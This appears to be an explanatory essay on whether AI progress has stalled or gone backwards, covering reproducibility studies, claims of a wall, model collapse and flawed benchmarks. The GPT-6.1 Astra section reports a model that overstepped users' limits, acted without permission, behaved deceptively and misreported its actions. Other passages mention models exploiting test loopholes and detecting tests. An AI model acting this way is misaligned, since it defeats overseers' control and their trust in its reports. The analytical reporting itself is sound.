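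Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, had a similar problem. For *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach collected 18 neural-network methods presented at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. With reasonable effort, they could reproduce the results of only seven. Simple methods, such as suggesting items similar to those a user had already chosen, often beat six of the seven. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods but didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear model from 2011.

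On one dataset, the best system recommended the most popular items to everyone. The item the user had chosen was in its top five 54 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the neural method.

Another of their comparisons shows how researchers can miss a stall in their own field. It included two neural methods that each recommended 50 scientific articles. The 2015 method found 5.4 percent of the articles a reader wanted, and its 2018 successor found 7.7 percent. A simple method that matched articles by their content and readers found more than 18 percent. The newer neural method would still have looked like solid progress to anyone who compared only neural methods. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues call this "phantom progress".

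The researchers tuned the simple methods but left the neural ones at the settings their inventors had published. This unequal treatment seems fair enough, since the inventors had chosen those settings for the same data. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones, and concluded that the field had reached "a certain level of stagnation."

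People often cite a study of pruning alongside these two, but it reached a different conclusion. Pruning shrinks a neural network by removing some of its parameters, the numbers it learns in training. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, gathered results from 81 papers and found that they used 195 different combinations of dataset and network. The most common combination appeared in only 22 papers. A quarter of the papers didn't compare their method with any other pruning method, and another quarter used just one for comparison.

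Blalock and colleagues also pruned more than 800 networks using a few simple techniques. The techniques' ranking changed with the network, the amount of pruning, and even which trained copy of the same network they started from. They concluded that pruning works, but that nobody could tell how much it had improved in three decades. The published record therefore couldn't have shown whether progress had stalled.

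#### The same test on language models

Recent studies have found the same habits in LLM research. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examined optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. Inventors of new optimizers had claimed that they trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice, but many had compared them with a badly tuned AdamW. In a training recipe that many of their papers shared, changing only AdamW's learning rate could double its speed.

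No rival optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a properly tuned AdamW, and the advantage shrank as models grew. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best were about 1.1 times as fast, which saves roughly 9 percent of the training data needed to reach the same result. This is progress, though much less than the papers claimed. The advantage could shrink further for frontier models, which are far larger, or it could level off.

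*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) is a closer equivalent of the metric learning study. It examines LoRA, which adapts an LLM to a task with less compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. Researchers have proposed many improved versions, some with claimed gains of tens of percent. Of 64 earlier papers, 46 had used a single fixed learning rate.

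The trouble with a fixed rate is easy to see in their results for one small model on mathematics problems. PiSSA is one of the proposed improvements:

| Learning rate | Original LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 0.00036 | 19.7% | 20.6% |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% |

A researcher who tested a single rate could find PiSSA three points better or four points worse, depending on whether it was the first rate or the last. At their best rates the two methods are 0.2 points apart, less than the variation between training runs. Across nine variants, Lee and colleagues found that good tuning brought all the methods within one or two percentage points of each other. They suggest that this way of adapting models may be nearing saturation, although they tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters.

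A small gap doesn't prove that two methods are equally good, because a study with few runs can miss a real difference. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026), which compares simpler methods with LLM methods for data arranged in networks, makes this point in its recommendations. It could recover the necessary data splits for only three earlier studies, so poor record-keeping still limits how widely anyone can apply the test.

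These studies cover parts of AI systems, and a system can improve even when one of its parts has stalled. In metric learning, replacing an old network with a newer one raised accuracy on birds from 41.1 to 48.7 percent without any metric learning method. Blalock and colleagues found that switching to a better network design generally helped more than pruning did. Frontier models could keep improving in the same way even if most papers about optimizers and LoRA added almost nothing.

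The equivalent test for whole models is to run the old and new models in the same harness. GPT-6 Astra passed a version of this test on ARC-AGI-3, where it led GPT-5.6 Sol by far more than better tuning of the older model could easily make up.

### Three recent announcements of a wall

#### Marcus in 2022

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine Nautilus. Developers were counting on scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to predict text better as they grow. Marcus argued that these were generalizations that might not last, and that predicting text well isn't the same as understanding it. He cited research finding that making models larger than GPT-3 helped little with truthfulness, toxicity, reasoning or common sense. He proposed combining neural networks with an older kind of software that manipulates symbols by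 explicit rules.

Reasoning improved almost at once. The following month Google announced PaLM, a larger model that solved 58 percent of a set of grade-school math problems when researchers prompted it to write out its steps. ChatGPT came out that November and GPT-4 the next March. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in about the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor had scored in about the bottom tenth. Analysts later disputed the exact percentile, but hardly anyone disputes that GPT-4 was much better.

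Marcus's claims about truthfulness have held up better. LLMs still make things up, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same low score on the component that includes this fault. Marcus has also argued that LLMs which write and run computer code vindicate his case for hybrids. He has a point, since running code is symbol manipulation. But these hybrids grew out of the deep learning systems he said were hitting a wall, so they are evidence against that claim even if they support his proposal to build hybrids.

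#### Larger training runs in 2024

The reports of November 2024 had better evidence because much of it came from inside the companies. The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had long championed scaling, told Reuters that the gains from enlarging pretraining, the text-prediction stage of training, had plateaued.

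In response, Sam Altman wrote on X that "there is no wall", and Google said it was pleased with Gemini's progress. Neither statement addressed the narrower claim that larger pretraining runs were yielding less than the companies had expected.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and its own figures support much of the reporting. GPT-4.5 solved 36.7 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 9.3 percent for the older GPT-4o, so pretraining was still producing gains. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model, solved 87.3 percent. OpenAI initially charged developers 30 times as much for text input to GPT-4.5 as to GPT-4o, and stopped offering GPT-4.5 to developers within months.

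The reports were largely right about pretraining, if "plateaued" means that the returns had become disappointing. They didn't support the broader conclusion that AI had stalled. The gains had moved to training models to reason. In December 2024, about a month after the reports appeared, OpenAI previewed o3, a model trained this way, which solved roughly three quarters of the tasks it was given on ARC-AGI-1.

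#### GPT-5 in 2025

GPT-5 disappointed many people when OpenAI released it in August 2025. Altman had encouraged very high expectations. On launch day a fault in the software that chose between faster and slower versions of the model made its answers worse, and some users were angry that GPT-4o had disappeared. Marcus called GPT-5 overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. The computer scientist Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this.

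GPT-5's improvement looked larger or smaller depending on which earlier model it was compared with. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, OpenAI reported 74.9 percent for GPT-5, 69.1 for o3 and 30.8 for GPT-4o. The upgrade looked modest to regular users of o3, which had come out in April, but very large to anyone who had last used GPT-4o. OpenAI's launch chart added to the confusion by drawing the bars for o3 and GPT-4o at the same height.

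Frequent releases create the impression of a stall even when the underlying pace is steady. Suppose a model improves by 40 points in two years. Users would see the whole gain at once if the developer released it only at the end, but releases every three months would split it into eight gains of five points, and the latest would seem minor.

Many commentators also took GPT-5 as evidence that making models bigger had stopped working. But in September 2025 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI probably used less training compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5. Epoch had to infer this because OpenAI hadn't published either figure. Its explanation was that OpenAI could get more for its money by expanding the later, reasoning stage of training on a smaller model than by doing another giant pretraining run.

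If Epoch is right, GPT-5 couldn't have shown that a larger training run would fail, because OpenAI hadn't tried one. But OpenAI would presumably have done more pretraining if it had expected excellent returns. GPT-5 therefore fits the 2024 reports about pretraining quite well, but it doesn't fit the idea of a general stall.

Later results don't fit the idea of a stall either. GPT-5 scored about 10 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test that GPT-5.6 Sol nearly mastered less than a year later. Even if training on similar puzzles explains part of that rise, the rise is hard to reconcile with a field that had stopped progressing in August 2025.

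### What the record supports

In all these cases, the most defensible claim was about one method. Rule-based expert systems stopped improving much, new metric learning methods barely beat old ones, and larger pretraining runs improved models less than their developers had hoped. It was a mistake to assume that the whole field would stall when one method did.

A replacement for a stalled method doesn't always arrive in time. One already existed in 2024, since OpenAI had released its first reasoning model two months before the reports of disappointing pretraining. The wait was much longer after the expert systems boom. Neural networks could already read digits in 1989, but they didn't become the main method in most of AI until the 2010s, when researchers had far more data and computing power. A stall in today's leading method could delay progress by a few months or a couple of decades.

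A run of wrong announcements also doesn't show that the next one will be wrong. If a trend lasts ten years and then stops, a critic who declares every January that it has just stopped will be wrong ten times and then right. Any trend that eventually ends will leave a record like this, so we can't use the record to judge whether the end is near.

Three failures are also a small sample. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a chance from few observations, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After three wrong claims, it gives the next one a (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 20 percent, chance of being right. Even this estimate assumes that the claims are independent and equally well supported, which they weren't. Marcus relied on published tests of models that developers soon surpassed, while the 2024 reports drew on people who had seen the results of new training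 runs.

Given the critics' record, anyone who announces another stall should identify the method that has stopped improving, compare it fairly with its predecessors, and show that researchers are still trying to improve it. Anyone who extends the claim to the whole field should also show that no other method is already taking over.

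## In what ways could AI research be going backwards?

People who say that AI research is going backwards may mean that researchers have moved away from work that would lead to AGI, that new models are worse than the ones they replaced, or that AI-written text is degrading the data used to train later models. These claims are independent, so one bad release wouldn't show that the field had moved away from AGI.

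### Has the field moved away from AGI?

Francois Chollet told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had "basically set back progress towards AGI by quite a few years". He guessed the setback was five to ten years (*Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, published June 2024).

Chollet said OpenAI had set back AI research in two ways. Four years earlier, he said, labs had published all their best results, and OpenAI had caused them to stop. He said it had also set off a wave of enthusiasm for LLMs that "sucked the oxygen out of the room" by drawing people and money away from other research. He called LLMs an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. He recalled that in 2015 or 2016 the field had perhaps a thousandth as many people but moved faster because they explored more directions.

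#### Secrecy

OpenAI became more secretive. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that when OpenAI was founded in 2015, it promised to encourage its researchers to publish their code. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no technical details, as Mike Knoop, who funds the ARC Prize, pointed out in an interview. Ilya Sutskever argued that secrecy is wise when AI is powerful, while others noted that OpenAI became secretive when its models became commercially valuable.

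Most published research has instead become more open. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11 percent in 2014 to 64 percent in 2024. They estimate that the share of papers whose results others could reproduce rose from 28 to 64 percent, but this estimate depends on an earlier study that tried to reproduce only seven papers with open code and data, and succeeded with six.

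These figures can't show whether Chollet's complaint is right, because they cover only published work. If a lab stops publishing its best work, that work drops out of the calculation, and the average openness of the remaining papers may even rise.

How much secrecy slows research depends on how long it keeps an idea from everyone else. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable reasoning model and published its method, so this secret can't account for much of a five-year delay. Other secrets may have lasted longer, and outsiders would struggle to count those that nobody has rediscovered.

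#### Narrowing

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for a loss of diversity in AI papers posted to a large preprint archive up to August 2020. They sorted the papers into several hundred topics, then measured how evenly the papers were spread across topics and how much the topics differed. On the measures that account for the number of papers in each topic, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017, though some of their checks showed a slight decline after that.

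They also found that research involving companies was less varied than the rest. The difference appeared consistently when they compared random samples of 1,000 papers. But when they adjusted for how much each organization published, it was clearly distinguishable from chance in only 5 of 18 versions of the calculation. Some of the organizations with the least varied research were universities, including MIT and Stanford.

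LLM research has grown to a much larger share of the field since then. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted keywords in 80,814 papers from five conferences. Fewer than 340 papers a year had a language-model keyword up to 2022, but 3,720 did in 2025. Keywords miss many relevant papers, so the real number is probably higher. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on LLMs' limitations, puts the LLM share at 75 percent for one language conference by late 2024. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) puts it at around 20 percent for the main machine learning conferences.

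So Chollet is right that LLMs take up a much larger share of research, but the field has also grown. The five conferences accepted 8,733 papers in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025. Even if half of the 2025 papers were about LLMs, the other half would outnumber all the papers accepted in 2022. Papers on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, rose from about 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, although some of these were about training LLMs.

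Some of the alternatives remain tiny. World models, the kind of system LeCun favors, appeared as a keyword in 4 papers in 2023 and 40 in 2025, which is still only about 0.2 percent of the total. Paper counts are also weak evidence of how money and computing power are distributed, since both may be much more concentrated than authorship.

The timing is a bigger problem for the case against OpenAI, because computer science papers started growing more alike seven years before ChatGPT. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the vocabulary of randomly paired papers overlapped. In computer science, the overlap has risen in an almost straight line since 2015, though the rise seems to have slowed slightly since 2021. This covers all of computer science, so part of the rise may come from AI taking over the other branches, which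 would make the discipline more uniform even if AI research itself stayed varied.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes work by Koch and Peterson, who found that several competing approaches faded rapidly from around 2014, as deep learning boomed. They partly blame benchmarks. If researchers must beat the top score to publish in the top journals and conferences, improving a proven method is safer than inventing a new one.

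#### The world without OpenAI

The claim that OpenAI delayed AGI by five years means that AGI would have arrived five years earlier if OpenAI had acted differently. We don't know when AGI will arrive or when it would have arrived otherwise, so people can argue about the delay but can't measure it.

Chollet seems to assume that without OpenAI, the same talent and money would have gone to a wider range of ideas. But much of that money came into AI because of ChatGPT and might otherwise have gone to something unrelated. Another company might also have started the same boom. Google invented the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, and had its own chatbots before ChatGPT. If Google would have started the boom two years later, OpenAI is responsible for two extra years of it, and it's hard to see how those could have set research back by the five to ten years Chollet estimates.

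The claim that LLMs are an off-ramp is easier to check than the length of the delay, because Chollet told Patel he would change his mind if he saw many cases of a model adapting on the spot to a task unlike anything in its training data. He also said that the ability to adapt while working on a problem "is everything", and not a detail that developers could easily add to a large model.

The ARC results since then, from o3 to GPT-6 Astra, largely meet his condition. The lab he blamed therefore produced much of the remedy, using the technology he called a diversion. The neglected ideas might still have led to similar results sooner. Sutskever accepts part of the complaint. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026.

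### Are newer models worse than older ones?

Users often complain that a model has become stupider since they started using it. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested this by giving the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* reports large changes in both directions. GPT-4 got worse at telling prime numbers from composite numbers and made more formatting mistakes in code, but it got better at questions that required combining several facts. GPT-3.5 got much better at the prime-number task.

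The first version of the paper reported a much larger drop in GPT-4's accuracy on primes, from 97.6 to 2.4 percent. Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, noticed that every number in the test was prime. A model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 percent without checking anything, and one that always answered "composite" would have scored zero. They concluded that GPT-4's behavior had changed and that the test couldn't show whether its ability had. They also pointed out that in the coding test, the June version often put formatting marks around its programs, so the automatic check failed to run them even when the code was fine.

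The revised version of "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" tested whether GPT-4 could identify primes in an even mix of prime and composite numbers. Its accuracy fell from 84 percent in March 2023 to 51 percent in June, about what it would score by always giving the same answer. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 had lost an ability. The prompt asked it to work step by step, and the researchers found that the June version was worse at following instructions. If it skipped the steps, it might have done well with a different prompt.

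To separate a changed habit from a lost ability, a tester can ask in several ways and compare each version's best result. The tester also has to repeat the questions, since the same model sometimes gives conflicting answers. Chen and colleagues' *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) found that the same version gave conflicting answers 2.8 percent of the time in one case and 7.0 percent in another. A fall of 33 points is well outside that range, but many of the changes users complain about may not be.

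The distinction matters less to customers whose software stops working after a model changes. A developer can change a model without changing its name, so customers may not know that anything is different. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

#### More right answers and more wrong ones

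In April 2025, OpenAI published figures showing that a new model had improved in some ways and become worse in others on PersonQA. This test uses factual questions about public figures to measure hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

| PersonQA | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (2024) | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 (2025) | 59% | 33% | 8% |
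| o4-mini (2025) | 36% | 48% | 16% |

OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more true and more false ones. If the last column consists of questions the model declined to answer, o3 attempted 29 more questions per hundred than o1 did, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong.

Whether o3 improved on o1 therefore depends on how much a wrong answer matters. If wrong answers carry no penalty, o3 leads by 59 to 47, but if each one cancels a right answer, o1 leads by 31 to 26. The two tie when a wrong answer cancels about 0.7 of a right one. Someone looking for ideas to check might prefer o3, while someone writing a biography without checking would be better off with o1. O4-mini was worse than o1 on both counts, but it is a smaller and cheaper model, so that comparison is weaker evidence about the direction of research.

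The rise didn't continue. OpenAI reported that, with web search available, 4.8 percent of answers from GPT-5 with reasoning contained a major factual error, compared with 22 percent for o3. Much of that improvement seems to depend on search. Without it, GPT-5 still answered 40 percent of the short factual questions in SimpleQA wrongly, compared with 46 percent for o3.

The small models changed more. On the same test, o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and declined to answer 1 percent. GPT-5's small reasoning model got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined 52 percent. The newer model was much better at declining questions it would have gotten wrong, but a ranking by correct answers alone would have put o4-mini first.

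#### GPT-6.1 Astra

The most recent case concerns conduct rather than knowledge. In September 2026, after internal tests, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship model. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which follows a report in The Wall Street Journal, the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests misreported what it had done.

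Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard, but the same persistence can make a model overstep its limits. In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, 10 involve an ordinary obstacle and another 10 involve a limit that the model must not cross. A model that stops whenever something blocks it finishes 80 tasks and crosses no limits, while one that always finds a way around finishes all 100 and crosses 10 limits. A test that counts only finished tasks would show the second model as a large improvement.

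Press coverage doesn't give a rate of misbehavior for GPT-6.1 Astra, so it is hard to judge how much worse it was. A more capable model can also look worse because it succeeds at more things. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations. The older models may have attempted attacks just as often and failed. Counting attempts as well as successes would show whether newer models are less obedient or only more capable.

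A model that becomes more capable but less reliable has regressed in an important way, particularly if AGI has to be trustworthy enough to work alone. But GPT-6.1 Astra was a candidate that failed its tests, and OpenAI's customers kept the previous model. Its failure would be evidence of a lasting decline if OpenAI couldn't make a model persistent without also making it disobedient, and if several successors failed in the same way.

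### Will AI-written text ruin later models?

LLMs learn mostly from text that people wrote, but LLMs now write a growing share of the text on the internet. Models can get worse when each generation learns from the output of the one before, a decline called model collapse. A 2024 paper in *Nature* by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the idea famous.

The process begins with rare things. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease, and each model generates 1,000 documents to train the next. Even if every model perfectly reproduces the frequencies it learned, there is a 37 percent chance that the first batch won't mention the disease. If it doesn't, the disease will be missing from the training data of every later model. The chance that this has happened is about 53 percent after two generations and 84 percent after ten.

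When models are trained on text generated by earlier models, rare topics can disappear while common ones survive, so the text becomes more uniform. The newer models also learn the earlier models' mistakes as if they were facts. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes model collapse mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data.

Shumailov and colleagues showed the effect by repeatedly retraining a small language model on its own version of a set of Wikipedia articles. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-colored tails. When they kept a tenth of the original articles in each round, the model declined much less.

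#### Keeping the human text

That last result points to the main objection, which is that developers keep their human-written data when they train new models. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) argued that collapse comes from replacing the old data and doesn't happen if developers add the new text to it.

A proof for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, shows how error builds up when models train on earlier models' output. Each model fits its data slightly wrongly and passes the error on. If each model's output replaces the old data, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total after *n* generations is *n* times the first model's error. If the data accumulate, the *n*th batch is only 1/*n* of the whole, and the error it adds is 1/*n*² of the first model's error.

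| Generation | Error if new data replace old | Error limit if data accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations are added. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in experiments with small language models and image generators.

Even with a ceiling on the error, it can be 64 percent higher than with human data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work by Kazdan and colleagues in which accumulating synthetic data produced a worse final model than training only on real data. Synthetic text could therefore make models worse without causing a collapse.

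The danger may also depend on how many different models write the text. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel, 2025) compared a single dominant model with a group of varied ones and found that the single model's performance declined faster over repeated rounds of self-training. When all the models were alike, larger models and datasets could make the decline worse. This is a second, different reason for Chollet's worry about everyone doing the same thing.

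There is little sign so far that the supply of text has become less varied, at least in science. Bekkerman and colleagues examined 2.5 million papers and found no significant change in the trend of lexical diversity (how rarely a text repeats its words) after 2022 in any of five disciplines. LLMs did affect the use of some words, such as "delve", which was almost absent before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. But these words were a tiny part of the vocabulary. Scientists edit their papers, so text elsewhere on the internet may have lost more variety.

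#### Evidence from larger experiments

The effect of training on synthetic text depends heavily on the kind of text. Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models for a 2025 study, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. With enough data, models trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy in predicting text five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Training on textbook-style material that a model had written from scratch worked less well and produced some of the patterns that the theory of collapse predicts. The study covered only one round of training on synthetic text, so it doesn't show what happens over repeated rounds.

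Developers of frontier models also select their training data. When a model generates puzzles and trains only on the solutions that pass a check, as ARC Prize suspects happened with ARC-like tasks, the check adds information that the model didn't have and removes errors that would otherwise accumulate. This works well in mathematics and programming, where software can verify an answer, but much less well in history or fiction, so a decline is more likely to start in those areas.

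Frontier models have kept improving since AI-written text began to spread across the internet, so there has been no severe model collapse so far. They could still be losing rare knowledge or unusual styles, because a model could get worse on obscure diseases and minor poets while its mathematics scores rose. A developer could test for this by training two otherwise identical models, one with recent web text and one without, and comparing them on rare facts from before 2022. If the model with the recent text did worse, and the gap widened with each generation, model collapse would have begun.

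## What can benchmark scores prove?

A benchmark score describes a model's results on one set of tasks in one harness, but people usually want to know something broader, such as whether models are getting better at programming. Scores on the best-known programming tests have sometimes risen when models weren't improving and stayed almost flat when they were.

### Two faulty programming tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real, publicly available software. The model receives the code and a written description of a fault, and has to write a fix. Automated tests that the model hasn't seen then check the fix. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after engineers removed bad problems from an older benchmark. Developers came to report scores on it whenever they launched a major model.

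In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. To find out whether the models or the benchmark had caused the slowdown, OpenAI took 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers check each one. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4 percent of the 138 had serious flaws. Most often the tests were too narrow. One problem's tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. Other tests checked for more than the description asked, such as two extra repairs in a problem that described only one.

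That makes 82 flawed problems, or 16.4 percent of the benchmark. If no correct solution could pass them, a perfect programmer would score 83.6 percent. The best model scored 80.9 percent, so even a large improvement in programming would have added less than three points and looked like a stall.

Some of the gains were suspect too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included that setting from the software's release notes. LLMs train on public code, which may include the answers. Researchers call this contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three reproduced details of some of the problems. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a description and its fix when given only the problem's ID.

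Thirty-one problems account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score rose in those six months. Memorization may not explain all 31, since a good programmer can sometimes guess what a badly written test requires. But by then the benchmark was poor evidence of either progress or a slowdown.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test with 731 public tasks. The best score on that test rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too, using an automatic filter that flagged 286 tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

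If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70 percent. The best model scored 80.3 percent, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Lax tests could explain most of that, because the engineers found that the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks was that an incomplete fix could pass.

But the errors can't explain the whole rise. Even if 34.1 percent of the tasks were broken, the higher of the engineers' counts, and the early model passed none of them while the later one passed them all, the score on the sound tasks would still have doubled, from 35 to 70 percent. Contamination could account for some of that increase, but OpenAI found fewer and milder cases than in the older benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

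### From the score to the ability

The most direct check for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of attacking flaws in software, but only 39 percent on a rebuilt version that used new flaws instead of historical ones, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's launch. The new flaws may also be harder to attack, so memorization may not explain the whole 61-point drop.

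Recent results from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, are strong evidence of AI progress in contest mathematics. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) gives them more weight than most results because the problems are new every year and the organizers certified the 2025 result. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points, after experts had translated the problems into a formal language and the computers had run for days. In 2025, its Gemini Deep Think read the problems in ordinary language and scored 35 within the students' time limit.

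The harness can also change a score without any change in the model, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, tests every model on SWE-bench Pro in the same simple harness for fairness, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. But a model may do better with the tools its developer built for it. Testers can track a trend with either setup, as long as they don't switch partway through.

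Even with perfect questions and a fixed harness, a benchmark's tasks may not represent the ability people care about. In SWE-bench, someone has already noticed and described the fault, so the score is weak evidence of whether a model would have noticed it or known whether it was worth fixing. Margondai and colleagues cite a review which found that nearly every benchmark it examined was weak either in defining the ability being measured or in choosing tasks that represented that ability.

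How much a model appears to have improved depends on the test. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 74.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, compared with 67.7 percent for the best other model in its table. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, it scored 41.3 percent and the best other model scored 21.3 percent. Fable 5.2 looks slightly better than its rivals on the first test and about twice as good on the second.

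Models may also behave differently during tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. A model that exploits a loophole may get full marks for work that a customer would reject.

### FrontierMath and its answer key

FrontierMath is much harder to contaminate because Epoch AI keeps almost all of its problems secret. Mathematicians wrote them for the benchmark, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. The hardest set, Tier 4, had 50 problems when Epoch introduced it in July 2025, and the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent.

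Between those dates, in May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the problems, the corrected version of June 12 addressed errors in 42 percent of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems that Epoch corrected and 12 that it removed, which left 338. Margondai and colleagues cite a much lower error rate, 6.5 percent, for MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

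Epoch corrected 12 problems in Tier 4 and removed 7, so the scores of 5 and 97.6 percent refer to different sets of problems. Epoch has made two of the problems public and scores models on the rest, so there were 48 scored problems before the correction and 41 after it. The 2025 model's 5 percent corresponds to two or three correct answers, and Astra's 97.6 percent to 40. Even if the 2025 model would have solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have solved at most 15 of the 41, or 37 percent, so most of the rise came from something other than the correction.

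Another worry is that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and can see part of it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved three of the 28 and five of the 20. If OpenAI had trained the model on the problems it could see, the model should have done better on those. Eight solved problems is a small number, but Astra's result is stronger evidence. Astra missed only one problem, and OpenAI can still see only part of the benchmark, so Astra must have solved nearly all the problems that OpenAI couldn't see.

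GPT-5 Pro's two runs also show how much chance matters in a small test. The model solved six problems each time, but not the same six. One lucky answer added two points, so luck could easily explain a gap of two or four points between models in 2025, but not a rise of more than 90 points.

Tier 4 can't record much more progress, because Astra's successors can solve at most one more problem than Astra did. OpenAI already describes the tier as saturated. Astra's score of 97.6 percent also doesn't show how much of a mathematician's job it can do. Each problem has an answer that a computer can check, often a whole number or a formula, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can write a clear proof or pick a question worth asking.

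### One scale for many tests

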